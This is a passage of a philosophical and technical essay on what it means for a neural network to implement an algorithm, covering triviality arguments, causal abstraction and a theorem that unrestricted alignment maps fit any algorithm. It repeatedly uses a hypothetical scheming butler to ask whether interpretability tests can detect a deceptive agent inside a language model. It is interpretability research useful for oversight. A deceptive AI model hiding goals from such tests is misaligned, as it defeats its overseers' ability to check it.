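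But Chalmers can handle the case in another way, which works even if Brown is right. He can move the boundary inwards and treat stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex as the input. The person isn't receiving any such stimulation but would respond to it, which is enough to satisfy a counterfactual condition. Brown's suggestion is even less of a problem for language models, because they always have text as input.

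Brown's other objection, which applies more directly to them, is that a combinatorial-state automaton can perform any computation in a single step. The rule $F_j$ can be any function of the whole previous state, so one set of components could hold the question and another could hold the complete answer at the next step. The definition then doesn't specify the intermediate steps that make up an algorithm. One could restrict each component to depend on only a few neighbours. Chalmers allows this restriction for machines that work that way, but he doesn't require it in general.

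### Parts that never do anything

Counterfactual conditions have the odd consequence that whether a system runs a program depends partly on machinery that may be idle throughout the run. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues against Chalmers on this point. He imagines a robot whose program supposedly gives it experiences, and which keeps reporting the colour of a red square in front of its camera. The input never changes, and at each branch Bishop deletes the path that the robot didn't take. This leaves a single sequence of states, which, as in his earlier argument, any open system can match.

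The deletions changed nothing that happened inside the robot during its run. If the robot had a vivid experience of red before the deletions and none after them, then deleting some unused instruction must have dimmed or removed that experience. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that counterfactuals make no difference to experience. According to Bishop, Chalmers objects that the final robot is no longer sensitive to its input and merely acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with a robot whose program is intact but whose camera link has broken, so that its image store always contains a red square. This robot would also call everything red, but Bishop sees no reason why its experience should change.

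This reply is weaker than the original argument, because the robot with the broken link would still respond differently if someone put a blue square in its image store. It therefore keeps the conditionals that the clockwork robot has lost, like the paralysed person whose visual cortex would respond if stimulated.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a related argument in 1989. As Chalmers summarises it, Maudlin asks us to imagine blocking a connection in an inactive part of the system, which changes only what would have happened under other conditions. Maudlin thinks it implausible that this could remove an experience, and he uses an elaborate construction to argue that cognition isn't based on computation. Chalmers says the argument needs a full treatment, which he doesn't attempt.

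I think Bishop and Maudlin raise a serious difficulty for the view that running a program is enough for consciousness. They don't show that it is wrong to include a counterfactual condition in the definition of implementing a program. If someone deleted every part of WordStar that wasn't needed to type one particular letter, the result would still produce that letter, but nobody would call it WordStar. People who worry that a network is scheming also have good reason to care about the paths it didn't use. They want to know what it would do if nobody were watching, or if a detail of the conversation were different, and a mechanism that can only reproduce one conversation can't do anything in either case.

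### Which states may share a label

Putnam's mapping, the clock and dial, and the record of inputs all put physical conditions with little in common under one label. In a 2009 paper that discusses and extends the triviality arguments from Hinckfuss to Chalmers, Godfrey-Smith says he thinks we need some limit on which conditions may share a label. Matthias Scheutz goes further and argues that matching physical states with computational ones can't overcome Putnam's theorem. He would begin instead with the functions that a physical theory, such as circuit theory, already assigns to a system.

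Chalmers puts his conditions on the transitions between states rather than faulting Putnam's states as unnatural. This seems to work fairly well for physically possible systems, provided the automaton has many parts that affect one another. But his proposal to require a uniform mechanism behind each transition comes close to what Godfrey-Smith wants, and it still needs a criterion for when two physical processes are similar enough to count as the same mechanism.

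### Applying the conditions to a transformer

Researchers can routinely test what a transformer would have done under different conditions, whereas nobody can return a rock to its exact condition at 12:00 and see what it would have done in a colder wind. They can run the same network on any other text. They can also carry out an intervention, which means setting an activation to a chosen value and letting the rest of the network run. The list used to read a schemer into an untrained transformer fails this kind of test, because a different prompt produces activations that aren't on the list.

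Another of Chalmers's constructions is harder to dismiss, because it requires a system that keeps a record of its inputs, and a transformer does. The vectors that the network looks up at the start record the whole text so far, as long as the text fits in the context window. One can therefore take any finite-state automaton with the same input-output behaviour as the network, work out which state it would be in after each possible text, and label the network's activations with that state. No prompt can refute this mapping, because the label for each new text is defined as whatever state the automaton would be in. An interpretation of the network as a butler with a secret plan that never affects what he says would pass every such test.

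Testing more prompts can therefore rule out an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit the network, but it can't choose between agents that would write the same text. For that we need the idea behind combinatorial-state automata. We have to find separate parts of the network for Crane's goal and his belief, put the goal from one text together with the belief from another, and check whether the network goes on as the table says. (Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when a simple model describes a larger system, is built around tests of this kind.)

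### Reaching the answer without the steps

A network may always have an automaton's current state in its activations without following the automaton's steps to compute it. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, discusses a 2022 result by Liu and colleagues on what they call shortcuts. His simplest example is an automaton that goes into state A when it reads a 0 and state B when it reads a 1, regardless of its previous state. The automaton takes a thousand steps to read a thousand symbols, but replacing each 0 with an A and each 1 with a B gives all its states in one parallel step.

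A light switch is a better test, because its next state depends on its present one. Let 1 mean "press the switch" and 0 mean "leave it alone". If the light is off at first and the text is 1, 0, 1, 1, the light is on, on, off and on. A transformer can work out all four states at the same time by counting the 1s up to each position and checking whether the count is odd, so it doesn't have to follow the light through each change.

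Klein reports that Liu and colleagues show that shortcuts exist for a great many automata, and that transformers can learn them through ordinary training. Liu and colleagues rely on the 1965 Krohn–Rhodes theorem that a chain of very simple automata can emulate any finite automaton. Some automata in the chain only reset, like the one with A and B, and the others only rearrange their states, like the light switch. Information flows in one direction through each chain, as it does through a transformer's layers. Roughly, the attention steps handle the resets and the small networks handle the rearrangements.

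A network that uses the shortcut of counting presses does not satisfy the strong conditional that Chalmers requires for running the automaton. Under that conditional, a system in the state "on" that then receives a 1 goes to "off", however it came to be in that state. Suppose we intervene at the third symbol and change the activations that stand for "off" into those that stand for "on". If the network were updating the switch's state with each press, the final 1 would now turn the light off. But the network still gives "on" for the fourth position, because it doesn't use its answer for the third to compute the fourth.

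A defender could say that we chose the wrong thing as the network's state. If the state is all the activations for the text so far, then each added symbol does lead to activations that represent the right next state. This is true for every text, but it is also true of Block's table, so it establishes little. Unlike the table, the shortcut network calculates whether the light is on and can use the answer. It seems most reasonable to say that the network represents the automaton's states but implements a different computation, which works by counting. This is the kind of one-step computation that Brown complained about.

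Klein himself speaks of emulating the automaton. To make this precise he uses the notion of covering. An automaton Y covers an automaton X if a mapping $\phi$ from Y's states to X's satisfies

$$\phi(\delta_Y(\sigma, q)) = \delta_X(\sigma, \phi(q))$$

for every input symbol $\sigma$, where $\delta_X$ and $\delta_Y$ give the next state of each machine. This is the simple mapping account with inputs added, and it relates one abstract machine to another. It can tell us that the chain of simple automata does the same job as the original. It can't tell us whether the network goes through the original's steps.

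Klein thinks language models may be calculating the states of some automaton that could have produced their training text. This automaton needn't resemble whatever produces language in people, because indefinitely many automata fit any finite set of texts. He calls the proposal speculative, and his examples come from OpenAI's first GPT model. If he is right, a network could track a schemer perfectly, representing "Crane is about to lie" in its activations whenever that was true, without a goal and a belief having combined inside it to produce the lie.

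Klein reports that shortcuts often work only up to a certain length of text, and that efficient ones shouldn't be expected for some automata. A standard example of such an automaton is one that keeps track of five cups as someone shuffles them. But a model can write down where the cups are after each swap and read its own notes. Each written state then helps to determine the next, which we can check by editing a note and seeing whether the later ones change. Similarly, if a model writes out Crane's plan before his reply, and the reply changes when we change the plan, we have better reason to say it is running a schemer than if it produces the same lie in a single pass.

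## The proof that any network can be mapped to any algorithm

Causal abstraction turns the idea of swapping Crane's goal for another butler's into an exact test. But in 2025 four researchers proved that, if the mapping between network and algorithm is unrestricted, almost any neural network passes the test for any algorithm that gives the same outputs and is small enough to fit inside the network.

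### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and rules, and each rule calculates one variable from some of the others. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the example of a circuit that looks at two pairs and checks whether they are both alike or both unlike. It has four inputs, $A_1$ to $A_4$, which are each 0 or 1. If we write $[\ldots]$ for 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false, the rules are

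$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

Psychologists have used tasks like this to study abstract thought, because solving them means recognising a relation between two relations. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but other primates and pigeons have not shown that they can.

We run the model by starting with the inputs and applying the rules in order. This requires the model to be acyclic, meaning that no variable depends on itself, either directly or through other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value and leaves the other rules unchanged. Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 1, 0, so the first pair is alike and the second is unlike. Then $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$. If we set $B_1$ to 0, $C$ becomes 1, because $C$ depends only on $B_1$ and $B_2$, which are now both 0.

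### Matching a network with a circuit

Let $L$ be a detailed model, such as a neural network, and $H$ a simple one, such as the circuit. To connect them we need a map $\tau$ from states of $L$ to states of $H$, and a map $\omega$ from interventions on $L$ to interventions on $H$. Geiger and colleagues require that

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, where $L_i$ is the network after that intervention. We can intervene on the network, let it run and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the circuit, and we must get the same answer. The simple mapping account has the same form but demands agreement only for states that occur without interference.

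*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't show where each of the circuit's variables is in the network. A stricter relation, called constructive abstraction, does so by giving each circuit variable a separate group of network variables, and a map from the group's values to the circuit variable's values.

Geiger and colleagues wire up a small network by hand to show how this works. Two of the units in its first layer are

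$$H_1 = \max(0,\, X_1 - X_2), \qquad H_2 = \max(0,\, X_2 - X_1)$$

and another two do the same for $X_3$ and $X_4$. If the first pair is alike, $H_1$ and $H_2$ are both 0. Otherwise one of them is positive. So the group $\{H_1, H_2\}$ corresponds to $B_1$, which is 1 when the two units are equal. The later units compare the two pairs. If we give the network an unlike first pair and then overwrite $H_1$ and $H_2$ with the zeros that a matching pair would have produced, the network carries on as if the first pair had been alike. The circuit does the same when we set $B_1$ to 1.

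Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In an earlier study, Geiger and others trained a network on the same kind of task and could not find the circuit by grouping neurons, but they found it after rotating the activations in a layer. A rotation describes the same activations using an equal number of new variables, each a weighted sum of the original neurons' activations.

A translation is any one-to-one re-description of a system's variables, such as a rotation. Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements a computation if we can translate the system's variables and group the results so that interventions on the groups match interventions on the computation. Their definition depends on which translations are permitted, which might be only rotations or might be every one-to-one map.

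### A second circuit that needs a contrived translation

A great deal depends on that class, as a second circuit from the same paper shows. It has the same four inputs and gives the same answers, but its inner variables are different:

$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2$$

$D_2$ computes the whole answer directly from the inputs, and $C$ copies it. $D_1$ has no effect on anything. With inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 we get $D_1 = 1$, $D_2 = 0$ and $C = 0$. If we set $D_1$ to 0, $C$ stays 0, whereas setting $B_1$ to 0 in the first circuit changed the answer.

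Yet the second circuit implements the first if we permit this translation:

$$B_1 = D_1, \qquad B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$$

The translation is one-to-one, and it gives the right value of $B_2$ for every input. To set $B_1$ to 0, we proceed as follows.

1. Translate the state $(D_1, D_2) = (1, 0)$ into $(B_1, B_2) = (1, 0)$.
2. Replace $B_1$ with 0, which gives $(0, 0)$.
3. Translate back. $D_1$ becomes 0, and $D_2$ becomes $[B_1 = B_2]$, which is 1.
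4. Let the circuit continue. $C$ copies $D_2$ and becomes 1, as in the first circuit.

The first circuit compares $B_1$ with $B_2$ at its last gate. In the second circuit, we make this comparison in step 3, while translating back, and the circuit itself only copies the result. To make the intervention work for all inputs at once, we would have to rewire $D_2$ so that it is 1 exactly when $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ. Setting one variable in the first circuit therefore corresponds to changing two variables in the second, one of which needs a new rule.

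Geiger and colleagues acknowledge a strong intuition that the second circuit doesn't really implement the first. But they are inclined to accept that it does, and they attribute the intuition to our standards for good explanations.

### The theorem and its five assumptions

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if we permit every translation. Their translation, called an alignment map and written $\phi$, separately converts each layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. A subset of these coordinates represents each variable of the algorithm.

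The test uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on both, translate both sets of activations, move the coordinates for one variable from the source to the base, and translate back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

The network then continues from $h'$, and its output must match what the algorithm would give after the corresponding swap. Sutter and colleagues swap in only values that the network itself produces for some input, possibly after earlier swaps.

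Their Theorem 1 states that every algorithm passes this test for every network, under some alignment map, given five assumptions.

1. **The inputs are countable.** One could put all possible inputs in a list, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts, because there are finitely many tokens and every text has a finite length.
2. **Every layer preserves the input.** Two different inputs never lead to the same activations.
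3. **Every output stays within reach.** At each layer, and for each possible output, some pattern of activations would make that output the network's first choice, with no ties.
4. **The algorithm fits.** The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for each variable to come after the variables it depends on, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
5. **The network solves the task.** It gives the same output as the algorithm for every input.

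Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, even though a network can throw information away. For two texts to produce the same activations, a weight drawn from a continuous range would have to take exactly one particular value. The probability of this is zero, and it remains zero when summed over all pairs of texts in a countable list. The proof ignores rounding. They don't prove the same for trained networks, but they ran a small trained network on 1,280,000 inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations.

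The third assumption can also fail, because a language model's final vector may have too few dimensions for some tokens in a large vocabulary ever to be the most likely. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### How the proof works

The proof works by choosing an alignment map for each layer of the network in turn. The main step is easiest to see with two texts about a butler, Crane. In the first, he wants to inherit and believes that the solicitor isn't coming. In the second, he wants only to serve and believes that the solicitor is coming. According to his table, he tells the truth in both, and we can suppose that a single token determines whether he lies.

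The map first gives each text its own label and writes that label into *every* coordinate. We use one coordinate for Crane's goal, one for his belief and one spare, so the first text becomes (1, 1, 1) and the second (2, 2, 2). In the goal coordinate, 1 means *inherit* and 2 means *serve*. In the belief coordinate, 1 means *not coming* and 2 means *coming*.

Swapping coordinates then produces combinations that never arise on their own.

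| Goal, belief, spare | Where the combination comes from | What Crane's table requires | What the map translates it back into |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | first text | truth | the network's own activations for the first text |
| 2, 2, 2 | second text | truth | the network's own activations for the second text |
| 1, 2, 2 | second text with the goal from the first | lie | a pattern that makes the network write the lie |
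| 1, 2, 1 | first text with the belief from the second | lie | a different pattern that makes the network write the lie |
| 2, 1, 1 | first text with the goal from the second | truth | an unused pattern that makes the network write the truth |

In the first two rows, we don't intervene on the network, so it gives its usual answers, which are correct by the fifth assumption. The network never produces the combinations in the other rows by itself, so the map could translate them back into any pattern of activations. For each of these rows, we look up what Crane should say and choose a pattern that makes the network output it. The third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists.

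There are also enough patterns to give each combination of texts and swaps its own, which keeps the map one-to-one. Small changes to the activations cause only small changes to the probabilities, so if one pattern makes the lie the most probable output, all sufficiently close patterns do too. That gives us uncountably many patterns, while there are only countably many combinations. The next layer keeps these patterns distinct, so we can tell which combination we started with and repeat the procedure there.

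With a real network, the list of labels would be infinite, but we can still give every text a different number and write that number into every coordinate. The spare coordinate stores the base text, in case a later step of the algorithm uses information from it.

Whoever constructs the map combines *inherit* with *coming* to produce the lie, and does so in advance by looking at Crane's table. Nothing in the network combines them. Translating back can involve the entire algorithm here, whereas in the second circuit it involved one small comparison.

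### Chalmers's record of inputs, without the added parts

Chalmers's trick for automata with inputs required a record of the input and matching behaviour. Two of the assumptions in Theorem 1 provide nearly the same things. The second provides the record, since activations that differ for every input contain all the information in the input. Chalmers had to add this record to his rock, but every layer of a transformer already has one. The fifth assumption provides the matching behaviour.

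Chalmers relied on separate parts to block the trick, because the records would then have to grow at every step. Theorem 1 avoids this growth because its coordinates are real numbers, each with infinitely many digits that can store information. The goal and belief coordinates can each hold the whole text without taking up more room.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is enough to give a different label to each of the 2.5 billion texts of two tokens, but not to each of the 125 trillion texts of three tokens. One could spread each label over several coordinates, but a layer has a limited number of those too. So Theorem 1 strictly applies to idealised networks, and its proof doesn't show how well a map that someone can build would work on a real one.

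The parts are also less separate than Chalmers's physical regions, because a coordinate of the alignment map usually depends on every neuron in the layer. Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, because it defeats an account that already requires the right causal structure.

### Training a map instead of constructing one

Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps exist in practice by training them with distributed alignment search, a method developed by Geiger and others. The researcher decides in advance which coordinates will stand for which variable, and the map starts with no information about the algorithm. For each training example, a program picks a base input and one or more source inputs, then works out what the algorithm would answer on the base input if some of its variables took the values they have on the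 source inputs. It adjusts the map to make the network more likely to give that answer when the matching coordinates are swapped in the same way. The network's own weights don't change.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of new test examples on which the network's first choice after the swap is the one the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map:

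- The identity map uses the neurons as they are, and a search picks out the best ones for each variable.
- Linear maps rotate the activations, possibly with a reflection.
- Non-linear maps are reversible networks, which are neural networks built so that every step can be undone exactly. Adding layers or making them wider lets them represent more complicated maps.

### Results on small networks

The first task was a version of the two-pair task. Each of the four objects was a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. After training, the network was right more than 99 percent of the time.

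Sutter and colleagues tested it for an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results, like the first circuit. With linear maps, accuracy after swaps was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. So whether a researcher concludes that the two comparisons have disappeared by the third layer depends on the choice of map.

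They then repeated the analysis on the same kind of network with random weights. This random-weights baseline shows how much of a result comes from the analysis itself. The most complex maps reached over 80 percent accuracy, where guessing would give about 50. An untrained network hasn't learned to compare anything, so the map must be mostly responsible for those correct answers.

In a further experiment, networks received three pairs and had to output "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One algorithm for this, And-Or-And, checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, and outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. Another, And-Or, checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, and outputs "yes" if both checks succeed. The two algorithms always give the same answer but have different inner variables.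 Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use And-Or-And and another to use And-Or, so that they knew beforehand which algorithm each one used, and then tested each network for both.

| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Linear map, second layer | Reversible network as map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | perfect | near perfect |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 75% | near perfect |
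| And-Or | And-Or | perfect | perfect |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 65% | perfect |

A linear map shows which algorithm each network was trained to use, but under the more powerful map both algorithms fit almost equally well. This seems to me the most damaging of the experiments for unrestricted maps, because both networks solve the task and the wrong algorithm for each still passes the unrestricted test. A critic could dismiss the results on untrained networks by saying that nobody would study such a network, but that objection doesn't apply here.

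### Results on language models

Sutter and colleagues also used Pythia, a family of language models convenient for this work because its developers released copies from many stages of training. They tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana".

The algorithm they looked for has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name. If we replace the variable's value for the sentence about the mango with its value from a sentence in which the giver is named first, the algorithm answers "Kristi", and the network should do the same. Each map could use half of the coordinates in a layer for this variable, and was trained for two passes over a million such swaps.

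Of the four model sizes, only the two larger ones learn to do the task, while the 31-million- and 70-million-parameter models fail at it. But with reversible networks as maps, Sutter and colleagues could align the algorithm with all four. Alignment was perfect when the weights were random. After full training it was somewhat worse for the two small models, perhaps because their activations had become harder to tell apart.

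They also followed the largest model through training. The model began to get the names right at around step 3,000. An eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect alignment at every stage, from random weights onwards, so its score can't be used to tell when the model learned the task. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached perfect alignment only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

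The proof suggests how a model can align with an algorithm for a task it can't do. A swap always sends the activations through the map and back, which lets the map insert the answer. In the tests on small networks, every scored example included a swap, so the network never had to solve the task unaided. The fifth assumption, that the network solves the task, ensures correct behavior when nobody intervenes, which these scores don't measure.

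Linear maps aren't necessarily safe either. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that they are, but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that a linear map sometimes scores higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may be learning part of the task itself. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unconnected features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible linear map, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

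### Where the trained maps failed

Sutter and colleagues found no map of any kind that worked for one algorithm, which stores the first object in the task with two pairs and works out everything else at the end. Theorem 1 implies that such a map exists, at least for an idealised version of the network. But accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing, even with the reversible networks.

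To find out why accuracy was low, they checked whether the network had discarded the first object. It had not, since no two of their 1,280,000 inputs gave the same activations. Accuracy was low even on the training examples, where it never rose above 55 percent. When they cut the training set from 1,280,000 examples to 1,000, accuracy on those examples rose above 99 percent. The map could apparently memorise a thousand examples but was too small to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

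The trained network also makes this function harder to learn by squeezing together inputs that call for the same answer. In its third layer, inputs that call for different answers were at least about 0.09 apart, but the smallest distance between two that call for the same answer was about 0.0003. A map that recovers exactly which object came first must rely on those tiny differences.

Geiger and colleagues conclude from this work that the right interventions are strikingly hard to find and that even reversible networks could not learn them. This is a fair description of the results for the algorithm that stores the first object, but not for the other algorithms, where the reversible networks did very well.

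The second failure came when the test set used new names. In the main experiment, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with completely different names in each set. They could no longer find an alignment for the untrained model, even with complex maps. For the trained model, the reversible network still gave perfect alignment, and the linear map scored reasonably high.

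So the map for the untrained model had probably learned how to handle particular names rather than names in general. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which means fitting the examples at hand so closely that the result is useless elsewhere. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new ones.

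They repeated the work on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random seed. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but they found no good alignment for it, which they attribute mainly to poor training of the map.

### Which agents the theorem covers

The fifth assumption requires a network to be good at a task, and any network meets it if the task is defined as doing what the network already does. For example, a language model, trained or not, perfectly solves the task of naming the token to which it gives the highest probability. With the task defined this way, the assumption excludes no models, only algorithms that would choose a different token for some text. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a schemer who lies where the model's most likely token begins an honest answer.

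This restriction is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem's algorithms can read the text directly as well as through their inner variables. For example, an algorithm could have one inner variable, "goal", which is *inherit* if the text has an even number of words and *serve* if it has an odd number. Its last step checks whether the goal matches the word count, and outputs the model's own most likely token if it does and "gravel" if it doesn't. Without interference the goal always matches, so the algorithm agrees with the model on every text. By Theorem 1, any model that meets the other assumptions implements this algorithm. This means there is a map under which the model has a goal that depends on whether the word count is even, and under which swapping in the opposite goal makes it write "gravel".

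In the same way, if a model's most likely tokens spell out Crane's line about the solicitor, we can use one map to read the scheming butler into the model and another to read in the loyal butler. Both maps pass every permitted intervention test. As in Putnam's argument, the unrestricted test therefore lets us distinguish one agent from another only by behaviour.

The theorem requires the algorithm to reproduce the network's most likely token, but not the probabilities the network assigns. Sutter and colleagues also restrict the theorem to deterministic, acyclic algorithms and leave others for future work.

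The restriction to acyclic algorithms matters for agents because an agent's state usually depends on its own earlier state. For example, Crane's belief affects whether he lies, and lying changes his belief, so a single belief variable would depend on itself. The usual remedy, which Geiger and colleagues mention, is to unroll the model through time by giving Crane a separate belief variable for each moment. Each variable then depends only on earlier ones.

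An agent unrolled into a thousand successive beliefs can't fit into one pass through a network with a few dozen layers, because the fourth assumption requires a later layer for each variable in the chain. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show that a transformer tracks the state of a light switch through a thousand presses in a single pass.

A network runs one pass for each token of a long story, and together these passes may provide enough layers. But Sutter and colleagues prove their theorem for a single pass, and a chain of passes raises a new problem. Suppose we swap Crane's goal in the activations behind the fifth token, and the network still writes the same token. If the program recomputes everything from the text before writing the sixth token, the swap is lost, whereas an agent with a lasting goal would keep the new one, and no map can fix this mismatch. If the program stores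 the altered activations and lets later tokens draw on them, as programs often do to save time, the new goal can persist. So whether the theorem could extend to an agent that lasts for a whole conversation depends partly on whether we count those stored activations as part of the network's state.

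## Restrictions on the mapping and what each rules out

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues depends on allowing any one-to-one function as the alignment map, so the natural response is to permit fewer maps. Researchers and philosophers have proposed at least six restrictions. Some limit the map itself, while others concern how it performs on new data, how the network uses the variable, or how the network came to be the way it is. Each excludes some absurd cases, but each also fails in some cases.

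### Linear maps

The most common restriction allows only linear maps, such as rotations, in which every new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. With a linear map, we can find Crane's goal only if it lies along one or a few fixed directions in a layer's activations.

Requiring the mapping to be linear makes sense because the units in a network's next layer start by taking weighted sums, so they can pick up a linearly readable variable in one step. Geiger and colleagues call linear readability a decent heuristic for when a later part of a system can easily use some information. They list studies that used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and the truth of statements in language models. These studies rely on the assumption that a linear map will find a variable if it is there, so they aren't evidence for it.

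The restriction excludes the contrived translation between two circuits in the previous section. One circuit compares $B_1$ with $B_2$ at its last gate, while the other only copies $D_2$. The translation made them match by setting $B_2$ to 1 when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal, which for variables that are 0 or 1 means

$$B_2 = 1 - D_1 - D_2 + 2D_1D_2$$

The last term multiplies two variables, which a weighted sum can't do. So under this restriction the copying circuit doesn't implement the comparing one, which is what most people would have concluded without the restriction.

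The best-known counterexample comes from Csordás and others, who in 2024 trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and keeps a running state. Geiger and colleagues explain that in these networks a vector's direction stores the symbol and its order of magnitude stores the symbol's position. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a symbol adds 1 to its own direction if it comes first, 0.1 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes third. The sequence "a b a" then gives 1.01 along the direction for "a" and 0.1 along the direction for "b".

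Whether the third symbol is "a" depends on the last digit of the number for "a". No single threshold on that number can separate yes from no, because 0.01 means yes, 0.10 means no and 0.11 means yes. The network stores the third symbol and repeats it correctly, but someone who permits only linear maps would have to say that it has no variable for that symbol.

It is unclear whether large language models do anything similar. One group reported a non-linear code for the board in a small GPT model trained on games of Othello, though later work questioned this. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. That is only mildly reassuring, because researchers who search with linear maps alone are unlikely to find one. Neuroscientists, who often use linear maps to compare brains with models, disagree about whether restricting the mapping to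 linear maps is too strict or too loose. For language models it can be too loose, since, as we saw, linear maps can link unconnected features in a way that imitates a variable.

### Limits on how much work the map does

Another approach restricts how much computing the map does, rather than its form. In 2011 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied this restriction to a version of Putnam's and Searle's argument in which a waterfall plays chess. Take $n$ possible starting states of the waterfall, $s_1$ to $s_n$, and suppose the laws of physics carry each $s_i$ to a different final state $t_i$. Let $\sigma$ be any reshuffling of the numbers from 1 to $n$. If we label each $s_i$ with $i$ and each $t_i$ with $\sigma(i)$, the waterfall computes $\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ could represent a chess program, the waterfall seems to play chess.

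Aaronson argues that someone using the waterfall to choose a chess move would need one program to turn the position into a starting state, and another to turn the final state into a move. He thinks it overwhelmingly likely that these programs would have to solve the chess problem themselves. More precisely, he conjectures but does not prove that for any chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs about as much time and memory.

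Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, had already met this difficulty when trying to identify the hardest of the problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast. They count a problem among the hardest if a weak program, usually one with very little memory, could solve every other such problem with help from this one. If they allowed any fast program, it could ignore the help and solve the other problems by itself, so every problem would pass the test. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if we can translate between them with a method too weak to carry out either one.

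For alignment maps, this would mean that a map must be too weak to run the algorithm it is supposed to find. The rule excludes the map in the proof of Theorem 1, which contains Crane's whole table. However, it works badly for small agents. Crane lies only if he wants to inherit and believes the solicitor is coming, and a single weighted sum with a threshold can compute this. Strictly applied, the rule would leave us almost no way of looking for him. Complexity theory also compares how the computation required grows as inputs get longer, while a given network has a fixed size. Aaronson accepts that this kind of argument can fail for fixed sizes, though he thinks it usually works in practice.

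The rule also seems wrong for a laptop that encrypts its memory. Suppose the laptop is running a simple program that adds two numbers. To find the program's variables in the memory chips, our map would have to undo the encryption, which could take more computing than the program does. The complicated map is acceptable here because the laptop itself undoes the encryption whenever it uses a variable.

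Cleo Nardo takes a similar approach to language models in a LessWrong essay, *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y*. The essay responds to people who say that a model isn't simulating agents but merely predicting tokens. According to Nardo's criterion, if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is really doing. Task X reduces to task Y if we can add a second machine to any machine that does Y so that together they do X, without using much more time, energy, hardware or money than Y takes. For example, a phone finds the shortest way to the pub in the sense that someone who wants to get there can use it with little extra effort.

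A commenter on the essay objected that copying a poem would then reduce to writing one, since someone could have the poet Rilke write a poem and then copy it. Nardo replied that neither task reduces to the other, because a photocopier can't write poetry and Rilke might be unable to copy a poem handed to him. The commenter then described someone copying a poem from a book while Rilke sits beside them and writes a different one. This case exposes a flaw in the definition, which doesn't require the second machine to get anything from the first. If the second machine can do the whole job alone, any two tasks that need about the same resources reduce to each other, using roughly twice the resources. Aaronson's approach would fix this by requiring the second machine to be too weak to do the job alone.

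Nardo's criterion has another limitation that is harder to fix. It defines a task by its inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish a schemer from a loyal butler who says the same lines. Several commenters objected that we often care about what happens in between. People once thought a machine would need general strategic ability to play chess, but chess programs turned out to have none. Another commenter mentioned Godot, a game engine that uses shortcuts to reproduce how light usually looks. Someone who thinks of Godot as simulating light will predict the wrong picture for a scene with odd reflective or translucent materials. Nardo accepts that every such description fails in extreme conditions, since a desktop computer wouldn't multiply matrices inside the sun's corona. But people who ask whether a network contains a schemer often want to know what it would do in unusual conditions.

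### Untrained networks and random labels

We can also permit any kind of map, provided we check how well it does when there is nothing to find. We can do this by running the analysis on an untrained network, or by keeping the trained network and replacing the labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the second method for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations.

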